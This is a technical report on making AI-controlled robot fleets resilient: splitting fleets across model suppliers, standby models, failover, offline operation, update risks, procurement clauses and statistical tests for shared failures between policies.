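Computing time, power and memory per model should keep falling, though by less than NVIDIA's figures suggest. NVIDIA claims that Thor has up to 7.5 times the AI computing power of Orin and 3.5 times the energy efficiency. Zhou and colleagues found that π0 ran 3.7 times faster on Thor. For policies that write out their reasoning, *Characterizing VLA Models* reports a speedup of only 1.4 times, because memory speed limits them and Thor's memory is only about a third faster than Orin's. NVIDIA's computing-power figure for Thor also counts 4-bit arithmetic, which didn't speed up any policy that Bukhari and colleagues ran on Thor.

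Makers may also use the gains to run a bigger first model instead of adding a second one. Jiang and colleagues estimate that a policy with π0's design but 16.7 billion parameters would handle at most about two calls a second on Thor, leaving little room for a second model.

Network delays will shrink as connections improve, but a robot will still lose its connection now and then. Better chips won't reduce the work of collecting demonstrations or the number of arrangements to test, and they won't make the second-best policy as good as the best. They can also cause more false stops by letting the checker run more often. At ten checks a second, with the same 0.1% rate of spurious disagreement, the checker would stop the robot 36 times an hour.

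## Should a fleet be spread over several suppliers, and can buyers require it?

Spreading a fleet over several suppliers makes sense when losing every robot at once would be much worse than losing half of them twice, and when the buyer can get a second model about as good as the first. Buyers can require it in a contract. But a supplier can satisfy a clause that only counts brands or providers without reducing the risk, so the buyer also has to ask what each supplier built its model from.

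Unlike voting or cross-checking, spreading the fleet makes no single robot safer. It only means that fewer robots fail at the same time.

### Splitting 1,000 robots

Suppose a company runs 1,000 robots on one model, and about once in ten years a flaw, a bad update or an outage stops them all. If the company moved 500 of them to a second, equally reliable model, each model would have an incident about once in ten years. The company would then have an incident about every five years, and each would stop 500 robots.

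The table also shows a fleet split between two models when two of every five incidents affect both, and a fleet split among ten models. The figures are based on the assumption that separate incidents are too rare to overlap.

| Arrangement | Some incident | All 1,000 robots stop | Robots stopped per year, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | every 10 years | every 10 years | 100 |
| Two models, no shared incidents | every 5 years | almost never | 100 |
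| Two models, two in five incidents shared | about every 6 years | every 25 years | 100 |
| Ten models, no shared incidents | every year | almost never | 100 |

The third row is probably the most realistic, because models from different providers share many errors. But its two-in-five figure is invented, and nobody appears to have measured the real figure for a robot fleet.

The average stays at 100 only if the models are equally reliable. If the second one has an incident every five years, the average rises to 150. A weaker model may also fail more often in daily work. If it fails on 2% of picks and the first model fails on 1%, and each robot makes 500 picks a day, the 500 robots on the weaker model add 2,500 failed picks a day. The company would be accepting those extra failures every day to limit the damage from an incident that happens once in ten years.

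### When the trade is worth making

Splitting the fleet between models helps when harm grows faster than the number of stopped robots. Suppose the company can cover for 400 robots with overtime and spare machines. With one model, an incident every ten years leaves the work of 600 robots undone, an average of 60 a year. With two models, an incident every five years leaves the work of 100 robots undone, an average of 20 a year. With three models, the company could cover any single incident. A hospital that relies on robots to deliver medicine or a warehouse with fixed shipping times might be in this position.

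Splitting a fleet between two models isn't worthwhile when each incident costs about the same whatever its size. If a robot injures someone and the company stops all 1,000 robots until it finds the cause, the whole fleet will stop almost twice as often with two models. The company can keep the other half working only if it knows which model version each robot runs and has good reason to think the other model doesn't share the flaw. A split fleet still makes the cause easier to find, since if only the robots on one model are hitting the tubs, the lighting is probably not to blame.

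Splitting a fleet among suppliers also does not reduce the expected number of injuries. A company mainly worried about injuries would prevent more of them by spending the money on a better model or on checks inside each robot.

The company also has to use both models within each job. If 500 robots on one model pick items and 500 on the other pack them, the packers run out of work soon after the pickers stop. A failure of either model would then halt the whole warehouse, so it would halt every five years instead of every ten.

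### A supplier on standby

Instead of splitting the fleet, the company can run its best model on every robot and keep another ready in case the first becomes unavailable. This avoids running a weaker model on some of the robots every day. If the switch works, it also lowers the average number of robots stopped, which splitting can't do. But it doesn't help when the model responds on time but gives a wrong answer.

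The standby has to differ from the model it replaces. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) describes an outage at NATS, which runs air traffic control in the UK. NATS had a main flight server and a second one always ready, but both ran the same software, so a hidden fault that shut down the first also shut down the second. The outage affected up to 1,900 flights and 230,000 passengers. Similarly, a copy of a robot's planner in another data centre would protect against a power cut, but not against an input that crashes the planner.

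Governments can also make a model unavailable. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), was ordered on 12 June to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The government was concerned about a reported way to bypass the model's safeguards, a concern Anthropic considered overstated. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it disabled Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Most access to Fable 5 returned the next day, with the large cloud platforms to follow.

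Neither statement mentions robots, and few operators would move a fleet to a model three days after its release. But extra servers would not have helped an operator who had done so, because the provider had withdrawn the model itself. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a customer with an older Claude model ready would not have needed a second supplier. An older model from the same company would not help if an order covered all of that company's models. A buyer outside the United States might prefer a standby from another country, or a model whose weights it already holds and can run on its own machines.

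Fable 5 also behaved differently when it returned. Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported technique but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The service notifies the user of a blocked request and sends it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A robot's planner would seldom send requests about software vulnerabilities, so this filter would rarely affect it. Still, an operator should retest a model after an interruption before switching the fleet back, and find out whether the service ever substitutes another model.

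### What a switch can lose

A service that switches providers in the middle of a task may keep responding but lose track of what came before. *ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) tested this with 150 text conversations, running the full set five times. Each conversation began with a fact, such as a preferred cuisine, continued with unrelated chat, and ended with a question about the fact. Just as the question arrived, the test made GPT-4o-mini fail and switched to another provider's model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

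The new model recovered the fact in none of the 750 switches when the system passed on only the last message, and in 744 when the system passed on the whole conversation. In the other six, it received the history but left out a detail, such as the day in a date.

The 0% makes existing products look more dangerous than they are. Pandey and Singh work for Metriqual, which runs a service of this kind, and they designed the comparison system to discard the history. But they describe at least one popular switching tool, LiteLLM, as sending the identical request to the next provider, and in the usual chat format that request contains the whole conversation. A robot maker should still check where the history is kept, because some systems keep part of it with the provider that failed.

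Suppose a worker tells the warehouse robot at the start of a shift that there is broken glass in bin 4. If the provider later fails and the standby planner receives only the latest order, to empty bins 3 to 5, it would send the gripper into the glass. The operator should keep its own record of standing instructions, completed steps and whatever the robot is holding, in plain text that any planner can use. The new planner should also get fresh camera images before it acts, because if the switch came in the middle of a grasp, the record may list a crate as delivered when it is still in the gripper.

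Changing the policy is riskier than changing the planner, because the new policy may be unable to continue from where the old one left the arm. This is a likely reason SWAP's random switching failed in simulation. It is safer to bring the arm to a known resting position before switching.

In the final run, the median response to a switch took about four seconds whether or not the system passed on the history. In the slowest 5% of comparisons, however, the system with the full history took at least 13.6 seconds longer. A robot has to be able to hold its load safely during such a delay. Pandey and Singh didn't test images, repeated failures or anything physical, so a real robot might take longer still.

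### When the whole fleet switches at once

The standby also needs enough capacity. In another test, 100 conversations switched at the same time to a free service that allowed 15 requests a minute. The system retried every two seconds, so the rejected requests all returned together and the service rejected most of them again. This continued until the system crashed. Pandey and Singh fixed the retries by doubling the wait after each failure, up to 30 seconds, and adding a random fraction of a second to spread out the requests.

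Spreading out the requests doesn't add capacity. At 15 requests a minute, 1,000 robots would need 67 minutes to get one plan each. If every robot needs a new plan every 30 seconds, the fleet needs 2,000 plans a minute, and the company has to reserve that capacity in advance. Other customers of the failed provider will be switching too, quite possibly to the same standby.

One of the prototypes also mixed up conversations. It kept all the histories in one shared store, and when 100 conversations ran at once, the new model often received parts of other conversations. Only about 28% of the switches then preserved the right context. Pandey and Singh traced this to their own test software, but a robot operator could make the same mistake and send one arm the record of what is on another arm's shelf.

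### What a robot can do while disconnected

A standby supplier is no help if the robot has lost its connection. *Reliability Engineering for Hybrid Robot-Cloud Systems* (Bogle and Corpuz, 2026) describes how Agility Robotics, maker of the humanoid Digit, handles this. Its robots work on unreliable WiFi, and moving around makes the connection worse. The system therefore stores data close to the robots while the link is down and reconciles the records later.

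This only works if the robot can safely receive the same command twice. Suppose the fleet software sends "move the next crate to station 3" and the connection drops before the robot confirms. If the software resends the command, the robot moves a second crate. "Make sure crate 12 is at station 3" has the same result however many times it arrives. Engineers call such commands idempotent, and Bogle and Corpuz list them as a requirement.

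How much a disconnected robot can do depends on what runs on board. If its policy and safety functions run on board, it can continue with the orders it has stored. Ten orders of 45 seconds each last seven and a half minutes, which covers the eleven-second outage that prompted Pandey and Singh's research but not an 18-day suspension. To keep working through a suspension that long, the robot needs another planner, even a simple one that follows fixed steps for familiar boxes and leaves the rest to people. If the policy runs on a remote server, the robot can only finish its current chunk of actions, often less than a second of movement, and then hold still. A humanoid needs its balance controller on board in either case.

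The robot should also avoid jobs that depend on knowing what the others are doing, such as entering an aisle that the fleet software may have since reassigned. It should have a time limit as well, because a disconnected robot can't receive a recall or an order to stop. After half an hour, for example, it could put down its load and return to its dock.

### Updates and attackers

Using more suppliers limits the damage one bad update can do, but gives attackers more ways to get in. Suppose a warehouse has 1,000 robots, and an attacker has a 1% chance per year of getting a malicious update through any one supplier. With one supplier, there is a 1% chance of losing control of the whole fleet. With two suppliers each covering half the fleet, there is about a 2% chance of losing control of 500 robots and, if the attacks are independent, a 0.01% chance of losing all 1,000 in the same year. Splitting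 the fleet therefore makes it harder for an attacker to stop the whole warehouse, but easier to take over a single robot and use it to reach the rest of the company's network.

A fleet that uses models from two suppliers may still receive both through one channel. Bogle and Corpuz describe a single Agility platform that delivers software, settings, models, calibrations and credentials to its devices over the air. An attacker who took over such a platform could reach every robot, whoever trained the models. A standby model also gives attackers another route, because one who can knock out the main supplier can force the fleet onto a standby that may be easier to fool.

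Staggering updates is a cheaper protection and works even with one supplier. The company could install each update on 20 robots, wait a week, and then update the rest. Ashmore and colleagues suggest something similar for aircraft software, running an older version alongside the newest one. They consider this suitable when the update only improves performance, but not when it fixes a safety problem, because the old version still has the fault. Staggering won't catch a flaw that is in both versions, or a malicious change timed to take effect more than a week after installation.

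### What regulators require elsewhere

Aviation has the most developed rules, but they apply to diversity inside one aircraft. No single failure in a large airliner may cause a catastrophe. In *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft*, the Certification Management Team of the Brazilian, EU, US and Canadian aviation regulators explains how this rule applies to design mistakes. It expects manufacturers to reduce mistakes through disciplined development and to design aircraft that tolerate those that remain. Building redundant channels differently from one another is one way to tolerate them, along with monitoring and the overall architecture.

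The regulators expect the manufacturer to search the design for places where one mistake could defeat several channels, add protection where it is feasible and useful, and document and justify the exposure that remains. They don't demand complete protection, which they accept may be impractical. The manufacturer has to update this assessment when the design changes. The regulators describe the whole assessment as inherently subjective, and they don't want the chance of a design mistake expressed as a number.

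Ashmore and colleagues describe how the Airbus A320 uses two types of flight-control computer, with different processors and different manufacturers. Each computer has one channel that controls and one that monitors, so there are four different programs in all. An air-conditioning failure, together with a batch of substandard components, once disabled both computers of one type, and the other type took over. The different design helped even though the cause was heat rather than software.

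Boeing had less success with separate software teams. In the project that led to the 777's flight controls, the teams asked so many questions about the requirements that they lost their independence. Most of the diversity in the 777's flight computers comes from three makes of processor and their compilers. Neither manufacturer claimed a measured benefit from using different software, and Airbus did not use it as a reason to develop each program less carefully.

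A long record without trouble does not rule out a shared flaw either. In June 2020, all three primary flight computers on an Airbus A330 failed at almost the same time as it landed in Taipei, and the crew stopped the plane about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The software had been used for more than 8.7 million flight cycles without a similar report.

Guidance for nuclear plants is more cautious about software diversity. Ashmore and colleagues quote a 2011 guide in which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission says that some form of diversity may be necessary on top of good design and quality assurance. The Commission also warns in the guide that versions developed from the same requirements may not fail independently. In a 2021 position, revised in 2022, an international group of nuclear regulators and their technical advisers asks for analysis of common-cause software failures across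 all of a plant's safety barriers. The group acknowledges that choosing diversity methods still depends on engineering judgement.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, is closer to fleet splitting because it deals with dependence on suppliers. Before signing a technology contract for a critical function, a firm must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace, and whether it would end up with several contracts with the same supplier or with closely connected ones. The firm must also weigh alternatives, such as using different suppliers, and have a plan for leaving, but the law does not require it to use two suppliers.

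None of these rules was written for robots, and the aviation regulators take no position on products other than large aircraft. It is unclear whether any robot tender or standard already calls for models from different providers, so a buyer will probably have to write its own clause.

A public buyer may have more reason than a single operator to spread its robots over several suppliers. Suppose twenty hospitals each buy 50 robots and each sensibly chooses the best model. All 1,000 robots could then run the same one. A hospital that picked another model would have weaker robots, while the whole region would share the benefit of fewer robots failing at once. A health ministry or a joint purchasing body can take that regional benefit into account.

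### Clauses that a supplier can meet on paper

The warehouse described at the start of this report bought robots from three brands, but they all ran the same model. A contract clause requiring several brands would not have prevented this, and several other clauses can fail in the same way.

| Clause | How a bidder could meet it without adding protection | Stronger wording |
|---|---|---|
| Two suppliers | Both adapt the same base model | Two base models from unrelated developers |
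| Two models in the fleet | 990 robots run one and 10 run the other | No model controls more than 60% of the robots in any one job |
| A standby model | The standby has never controlled these robots | The standby does 5% of the normal work every week |
| Separate hosting | Two services rent space in one data centre | Each supplier names its data centres and network links |
| Different models at delivery | A later update moves both to one base model | 60 days' notice of a new base model, with a right to refuse it |

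The buyer can also undo the diversity by giving both suppliers the same demonstration recordings. But it has to explain the job well enough for both to do it, and Boeing's teams had trouble with this. A reasonable compromise is to give both suppliers the same task description and have each collect its own data.

Before awarding a contract, the buyer needs to check what the bidders' systems have in common. Two invented bids for the warehouse might look like this.

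| Information to request | Bid A | Bid B | What they share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model and version | Model M, version 3 | Model N, version 1 | Nothing known |
| Image encoder | SigLIP | SigLIP 2 | Closely related encoders |
| Data sources | Own recordings and Open X-Embodiment | Open X-Embodiment and the buyer's recordings | One public data set |
| Hosting | On the robot | Cloud service, with its region named | Nothing |
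| Update path | Supplier signs, buyer's fleet software installs | Supplier signs, buyer's fleet software installs | The buyer's fleet software |
| Standby | Fixed steps for familiar boxes | Older version of model N | Nothing known |

These bids would meet a requirement for two base models, but they would still be a poor pair for detecting clear tubs because their encoders are so similar and both policies learned partly from the same recordings. The buyer might accept this weakness and add a scale under the shelf, or ask one bidder for a different encoder. Either way, the fleet software needs separate protection.

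Some suppliers will refuse to disclose their data sources, and others won't know them, as may happen when a company adapts another provider's closed model. The buyer can accept confidential answers, perhaps through an independent assessor, and should treat any unknown source as shared with the other suppliers. Disclosure can show that two models have a part in common, but the buyer needs tests to establish whether they fail together.

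### Price, compatibility and too few suppliers

Suppose the company that can cover for 400 robots loses $500 a day for each robot whose work goes undone. If the models share no incidents, splitting the fleet saves an average of about $60,000 a year when incidents last three days and $360,000 when they last 18. If two in five incidents hit both models, the savings fall by 40%. Suppose splitting the fleet also loses the company a 2% volume discount on 1,000 robots that cost $50,000 each. That is $1 million, or $100,000 a year over ten years, before the cost of maintaining a second model. Splitting the fleet therefore isn't worth it if incidents last three days, but may be if they last 18.

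Compatibility is a serious obstacle because each policy must be tuned and tested separately on the buyer's robots. According to Jayaraj, an executive at an agricultural robotics company, the software for Physical Intelligence's policies needs more than 8 GB of graphics memory to run, 22.5 GB for light tuning and 70 GB for full tuning. Language models are much easier to swap, so having two suppliers is more realistic for the planner than for the policy.

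Robots and workplaces also change after the buyer has approved them. Jayaraj's examples include cameras that shift, grippers that lose stiffness and dirt that builds up over weeks. A standby policy that passed its tests in January may fail in June even though its files have not changed. This is why the table gives the standby a suggested 5% of the normal work. The drawbacks are that technicians must learn to diagnose two systems and each supplier gets fewer fault records from which to improve its model.

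For some jobs there may be only one good model. A contract clause requiring two could then attract no bids, or force the buyer to run half the fleet on a model that does the job badly. Splitting a fleet also rarely suits a small buyer. A workshop with ten robots would probably do better to plan how people will cover for them. Buyers in either position could still ask for the means to change supplier later, such as the right to keep their own demonstration recordings and fault logs, a documented interface between the policy and the robot's controller, and a tested way to keep essential work going if the provider withdraws the model. These measures don't limit the damage in the first hour of a failure, but they can shorten an interruption that would otherwise last for weeks.

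## How can a maker or buyer test whether the diversity is real?

A maker or buyer can run all the models on the same trials and count the trials on which every model fails. If that count is close to what independent failures would produce, the extra models give nearly the protection expected of them. Most of the work is in running enough trials and choosing ones that expose shared weaknesses.

### Counting shared failures

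The test has five steps.

1. Write a list of trials in advance, each with a fixed object, position, lighting, instruction and starting pose.
2. Decide what counts as a failure, and list collisions separately from tasks the robot merely didn't finish.
3. Run every model on every trial from the same start, in random order.
4. Log each outcome with the trial's number, the model's exact version and the way it failed.
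5. Count the trials on which all the models failed, and compare that with the number independence predicts.

Each model should start from identical conditions, because loosely controlled ones can hide the differences between models. *CLIFT* (2026), a paper on humanoid policies, therefore uses the same fixed scene layouts for every model, with 100 attempts per task. The person judging each attempt should also not know which model is controlling the robot, as in *RoboArena*'s double-blind comparisons.

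The table shows invented results for two policies over 300 trials.

| | B succeeds | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 243 | 27 | 270 |
| A fails | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 255 | 45 | 300 |

A fails on 10% of trials and B on 15%. Nogueira and colleagues used the following calculation for machine-written programs, and it works equally well for robots:

expected shared failures = (A's failures × B's failures) / trials = (30 × 45) / 300 = 4.5

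The two policies actually failed together 18 times, four times as often. To check whether chance could explain this, divide the gap by the standard deviation that independence implies:

√(30 × 45 × 270 × 255 / (300² × 299)) ≈ 1.86

B also failed in 18 of the 30 cases where A failed, which is 13.5 more than expected if the failures were independent. That gap is about 7.3 standard deviations, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Switching to B could have prevented at most 12 of A's failures, compared with about 25 if the failures had been independent.

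With three or more models, the tester should directly count the trials on which all of them fail, because Chen proved that pairwise figures don't determine that number. If the robot will use a majority vote, the tester should also count the trials on which most of the models fail.

An ordinary comparison of two policies can show which is better, but it leaves out how often both fail on the same trial, which a buyer needs to know to test diversity. In the paired method of *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026), for example, a trial on which both policies fail adds nothing to the measured difference between them.

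### How many trials are enough?

Suppose the two policies never fail together in 300 trials. The true rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of a clean record over n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n

If no shared failure occurs in 300 trials, the upper bound on the shared failure rate is about 1%, and for 3,000 trials it is 0.1%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a shared failure. At three minutes per attempt, including the reset, running that many trials with two policies would take 3,000 hours of robot time. Measuring each policy's failure rate in a few hundred trials and multiplying the two rates assumes the independence the test is supposed to check.

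Once there are some shared failures, the usual tool is the Clopper-Pearson interval. Its upper end is the rate at which a count as low as the observed one would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its lower end is the rate at which a count as high would occur only 2.5% of the time. For the 18 shared failures in the example, it runs from about 3.6% to 9.3%. For three shared failures in 300 trials, it runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%, so the true rate could be nearly three times the measured 1%. (The 3/n rule leaves all 5% on the upper side, so it gives a slightly lower bound than the two-sided interval.)

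*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) chooses the Clopper-Pearson interval over the narrower Wilson interval because Clopper-Pearson maintains its stated confidence level at every sample size. The Wilson interval can fall short of that level when the rate is close to zero, as a buyer hopes it will be.

The guarantee requires the trials to be independent draws from the same distribution, as *CORE-RL* (2026) states. Repeating ten shelf layouts 30 times each does not give 300 independent trials, and the results are weak evidence about an eleventh layout.

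A buyer should also fix the pass mark before testing. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate of shared failures is below 1% takes 299 trials with no shared failure, 473 with one, or 773 with three. If the buyer keeps adding trials after each disappointing result until the test passes, the real confidence will be lower than 95%.

### Looking for the hard cases

Two policies that tend to fail on the same cases can still look like a good pair when results are averaged over ordinary trials. If each policy fails on 1% of ordinary cases, 300 trials will probably include about three failures of each, too few to show whether the failures overlap. Hard cases produce more failures and so give more information about the overlap.

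The tester should then analyse hard and ordinary cases separately, as Nogueira and colleagues did with their edge cases. In the invented example, 60 of the 300 trials might be hard cases because they involved clear plastic, glare or crowded shelves.

| | 240 ordinary trials | 60 hard trials |
|---|---|---|
| A fails | 6 | 24 |
| B fails | 15 | 30 |
| Shared failures expected | 0.4 | 12 |
| Shared failures observed | 2 | 16 |

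The expected total rises from 4.5 to 12.4, as Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty model predicts. The remaining gap may come from a blind spot the models share, or from differences in difficulty within the hard group.

The 6% shared failure rate also depends on the tester's choice to make a fifth of the trials hard. If only 2% of the warehouse's real cases are hard, the estimated rate is 98% × 2/240 + 2% × 16/60, or about 1.4%. So the buyer needs to know how often each kind of case occurs in the job.

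Testing on hard cases can also reduce the number of trials needed to check a strict target. If 2% of cases are hard and all shared failures occur among them, an overall shared failure rate of 1 in 10,000 means a rate of 0.5% on the hard cases. About 600 hard trials without a shared failure would establish that, instead of 30,000 trials on the usual mix of cases. The saving disappears if ordinary cases also cause shared failures.

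Published robustness tests can suggest what to vary in such a test. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed the simulated LIBERO tasks in seven ways and tested ten VLAs. Each model did worst when either the camera was moved or the starting pose was changed. π0 succeeded on 94.2% of the original tasks and OpenVLA-OFT on 97.1%, so both failed on at most 2.9%. With changed starting poses, their success rates fell to 6.6% and 37.2%. Even if they never succeeded on the same trial, both failed on at least 56% of trials.

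Some pairs differed in more useful ways. When the cameras were moved, π0-FAST succeeded on 66.4% of tasks and UniVLA on 4.3%. When the starting poses were changed, UniVLA succeeded on 50.3% and π0-FAST on 24.8%. Newer policies have different weak points. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that its policy succeeds on 96.2% of tasks with changed starting poses but only 58.4% with rearranged objects. A buyer should therefore test the current versions.

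Rewording the instruction is a weak test, because a policy may ignore the instruction. When Fei and colleagues deleted it, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, its success rate fell to nearly zero, and the arm often went for the original object. Two policies that do this would fetch the same wrong item. So the trials should include requests for an unexpected object as well as reworded versions of the usual request.

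### Broken cameras and stiff joints

All the models on a robot share its cameras and joints, so the test should include faults in both. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 on simulated LIBERO tasks, with one camera showing the scene and another on the wrist. They either turned one camera's image black or froze it, so that the policy kept receiving an old picture.

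The table gives success rates over 450 episodes per condition. The fault was present from the start of each episode, and the policy had access to the arm's own position readings. The last column assumes that both policies faced the same 450 starts.

| Fault | π0.5 | GR00T | Both fail on at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1% | 98.7% | 0% |
| Scene camera black | 28.9% | 51.6% | 19.5% |
| Wrist camera black | 13.1% | 12.2% | 74.7% |
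| Scene camera frozen | 5.8% | 9.3% | 84.9% |
| Wrist camera frozen | 3.6% | 0.0% | 96.4% |

Suh and colleagues did not count joint failures, but the success rates set a minimum. With a black wrist camera, the two policies' success rates add up to 25.3%, so both must have failed in at least 74.7% of trials.

The two VLAs largely failed alike, except when the scene camera went black. In one group of tasks, both also drove a joint past its speed limit much more often when the wrist camera image froze than when it went black. GR00T did so in 82% of episodes with a frozen image and 3.3% with a black one, and π0.5 did so in 38% and 0%.

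Rare faults can cause most of the shared failures. If the two policies failed independently when their cameras worked, both would fail on about 0.09% of attempts. A wrist camera that froze on 1% of attempts would add almost one percentage point to that rate.

A repair that helps one policy may harm the other. Replacing the faulty image's internal signals with an average from normal images helped π0.5 when the scene camera went black, but made GR00T worse.

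Suh and colleagues also ran π0.5 on a real arm, ten times per condition. It succeeded nine times when the scene camera's image was black, far more often than in simulation. It never succeeded with either wrist-camera fault, but ten failures in ten attempts show only that the failure rate is above about 74%. They did not run GR00T on the real arm, so nobody knows whether GR00T would have failed on the same attempts.

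In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 on a simulated seven-joint arm. They locked one joint, narrowed its range of motion or increased its friction, and ran 2,000 episodes per condition.

| Locked joint | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.8% | 57.4% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 27.4% | 37.5% |
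| 3 | 4.7% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 79.0% | 85.2% |
| 5 | 78.2% | 86.9% |
| 6 | 58.2% | 66.7% |

Both policies were weakest on the same joints. With joint 1 locked, both failed in every episode, and with joint 3 locked, both failed in at least 90% of episodes. Some of these tasks were probably impossible for any policy, because the arm could no longer reach where it needed to. Increased friction is a fairer test, since Jo, Kwon and colleagues consider the tasks still feasible. With the friction in joint 3 at 150 times its normal level, the policies succeeded in only 5.9% and 9.6% of episodes.

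A second VLA would therefore be a poor defence against a worn joint. A small network could identify the faulty joint from recent movement, which suggests a monitor comparing commanded and actual motion would help more. A maker should begin such tests in simulation. Jo, Kwon and colleagues locked only two joints on their real arm, partly to avoid damaging it.

### After the first different movement

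Two policies that start from the same scene can soon face different ones. Suppose policy A brushes the tub and moves it 3 cm to the left, while policy B reaches past it. As *WorldToken* (2026) points out, even a small error changes later images, object positions and contacts. If both policies later fail, A may have failed only because it made its own task harder.

This matters little to a buyer who splits a fleet, because complete runs from the same start show whether a robot running A and a robot running B would both fail on the same tub. Those runs don't show whether B could detect A's mistake halfway through or take over from the position A left, which matters for a checker, a router or a standby.

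Replaying recorded scenes partly answers these questions. The tester feeds B the images recorded while A was in control and compares B's outputs with A's in the seconds before A's mistake. This works well for planners, detectors and checkers, because the tester can mark their outputs right or wrong without moving the robot. It works less well for policies, because the recording shows only the results of A's actions, even where B would have acted differently.

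*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) shows how misleading recordings can be. Cowling compared four kinds of policy's scores on recorded demonstrations with their results in 930 attempts to put a ball in a basket with a real arm. For policies trained on 200 demonstrations, lower error on the recordings went with worse results on the arm. The policy with the lowest error succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts. In the most common failure, the arm never left its resting position. The recordings could not contain this failure because the person demonstrating had always moved. The study is a company preprint covering one task on one cheap arm, but recordings of good demonstrations would miss such failures elsewhere too. Recordings for replay should therefore include failed runs as well as good demonstrations.

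In simulation, the tester can save the scene just before A's mistake, restore it and let B continue. Jo, Kwon and colleagues ran a similar test in which they locked a joint for a while, released it and let the policy continue. The longer the joint had been locked, the fewer tasks the policy completed, even though the arm now worked properly. A tester could use the same method to find how late a standby can take over.

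But simulators also have errors, and clear plastic and slippery contact are hard to model. *Hydra-0* (2026) describes a learned simulator that reproduced the success rates of five policies to within 5.7 percentage points on average, by replaying their recorded movements. That is accurate enough to rank policies, but not to measure a shared failure rate of 1%. A maker can use simulation to find scenes in which both policies fail, then repeat those scenes, along with some randomly chosen ones, on the real robot.

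### When to repeat the test

The buyer should repeat the test after every update to any of the models, even if the supplier says the update contains no new data. In Cowling's study, retraining on the same data changed behaviour. Four copies of SmolVLA learned from the same 200 demonstrations and differed only in their random starting values. They began to move in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten attempts, although their errors on recorded demonstrations differed by only about 1%.

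If only A has changed, the buyer can reuse B's logged results and rerun A on the same trials. For 300 trials at three minutes each, that takes 15 hours. B's old results are no longer useful if someone moves a camera or changes the gripper. The buyer should also keep some trials secret and replace them regularly, because a supplier could train its model on any trials it knows about.

### What a supplier should hand over

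Neither supplier can measure the shared failure rate alone, because each has only its own model. The buyer, or an independent tester, has to give both suppliers the same trials and ask each for:

- a fixed version label for every model, with notice before it changes;
- the outcome of every trial, with its starting conditions and a video;
- the images, instructions and outputs from failed runs, with times, so that the tester can replay them to the other model;
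- a list of known weaknesses, including any trials the supplier has excluded;
- a copy or service that the buyer may run beside a competitor's model.

The failure logs should describe what happened, because two policies may drop the same box for different reasons. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* warns that a log may lack a type of failure only because there were few trials.

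If the suppliers provide only overall success rates, the buyer can calculate limits but not the answer.
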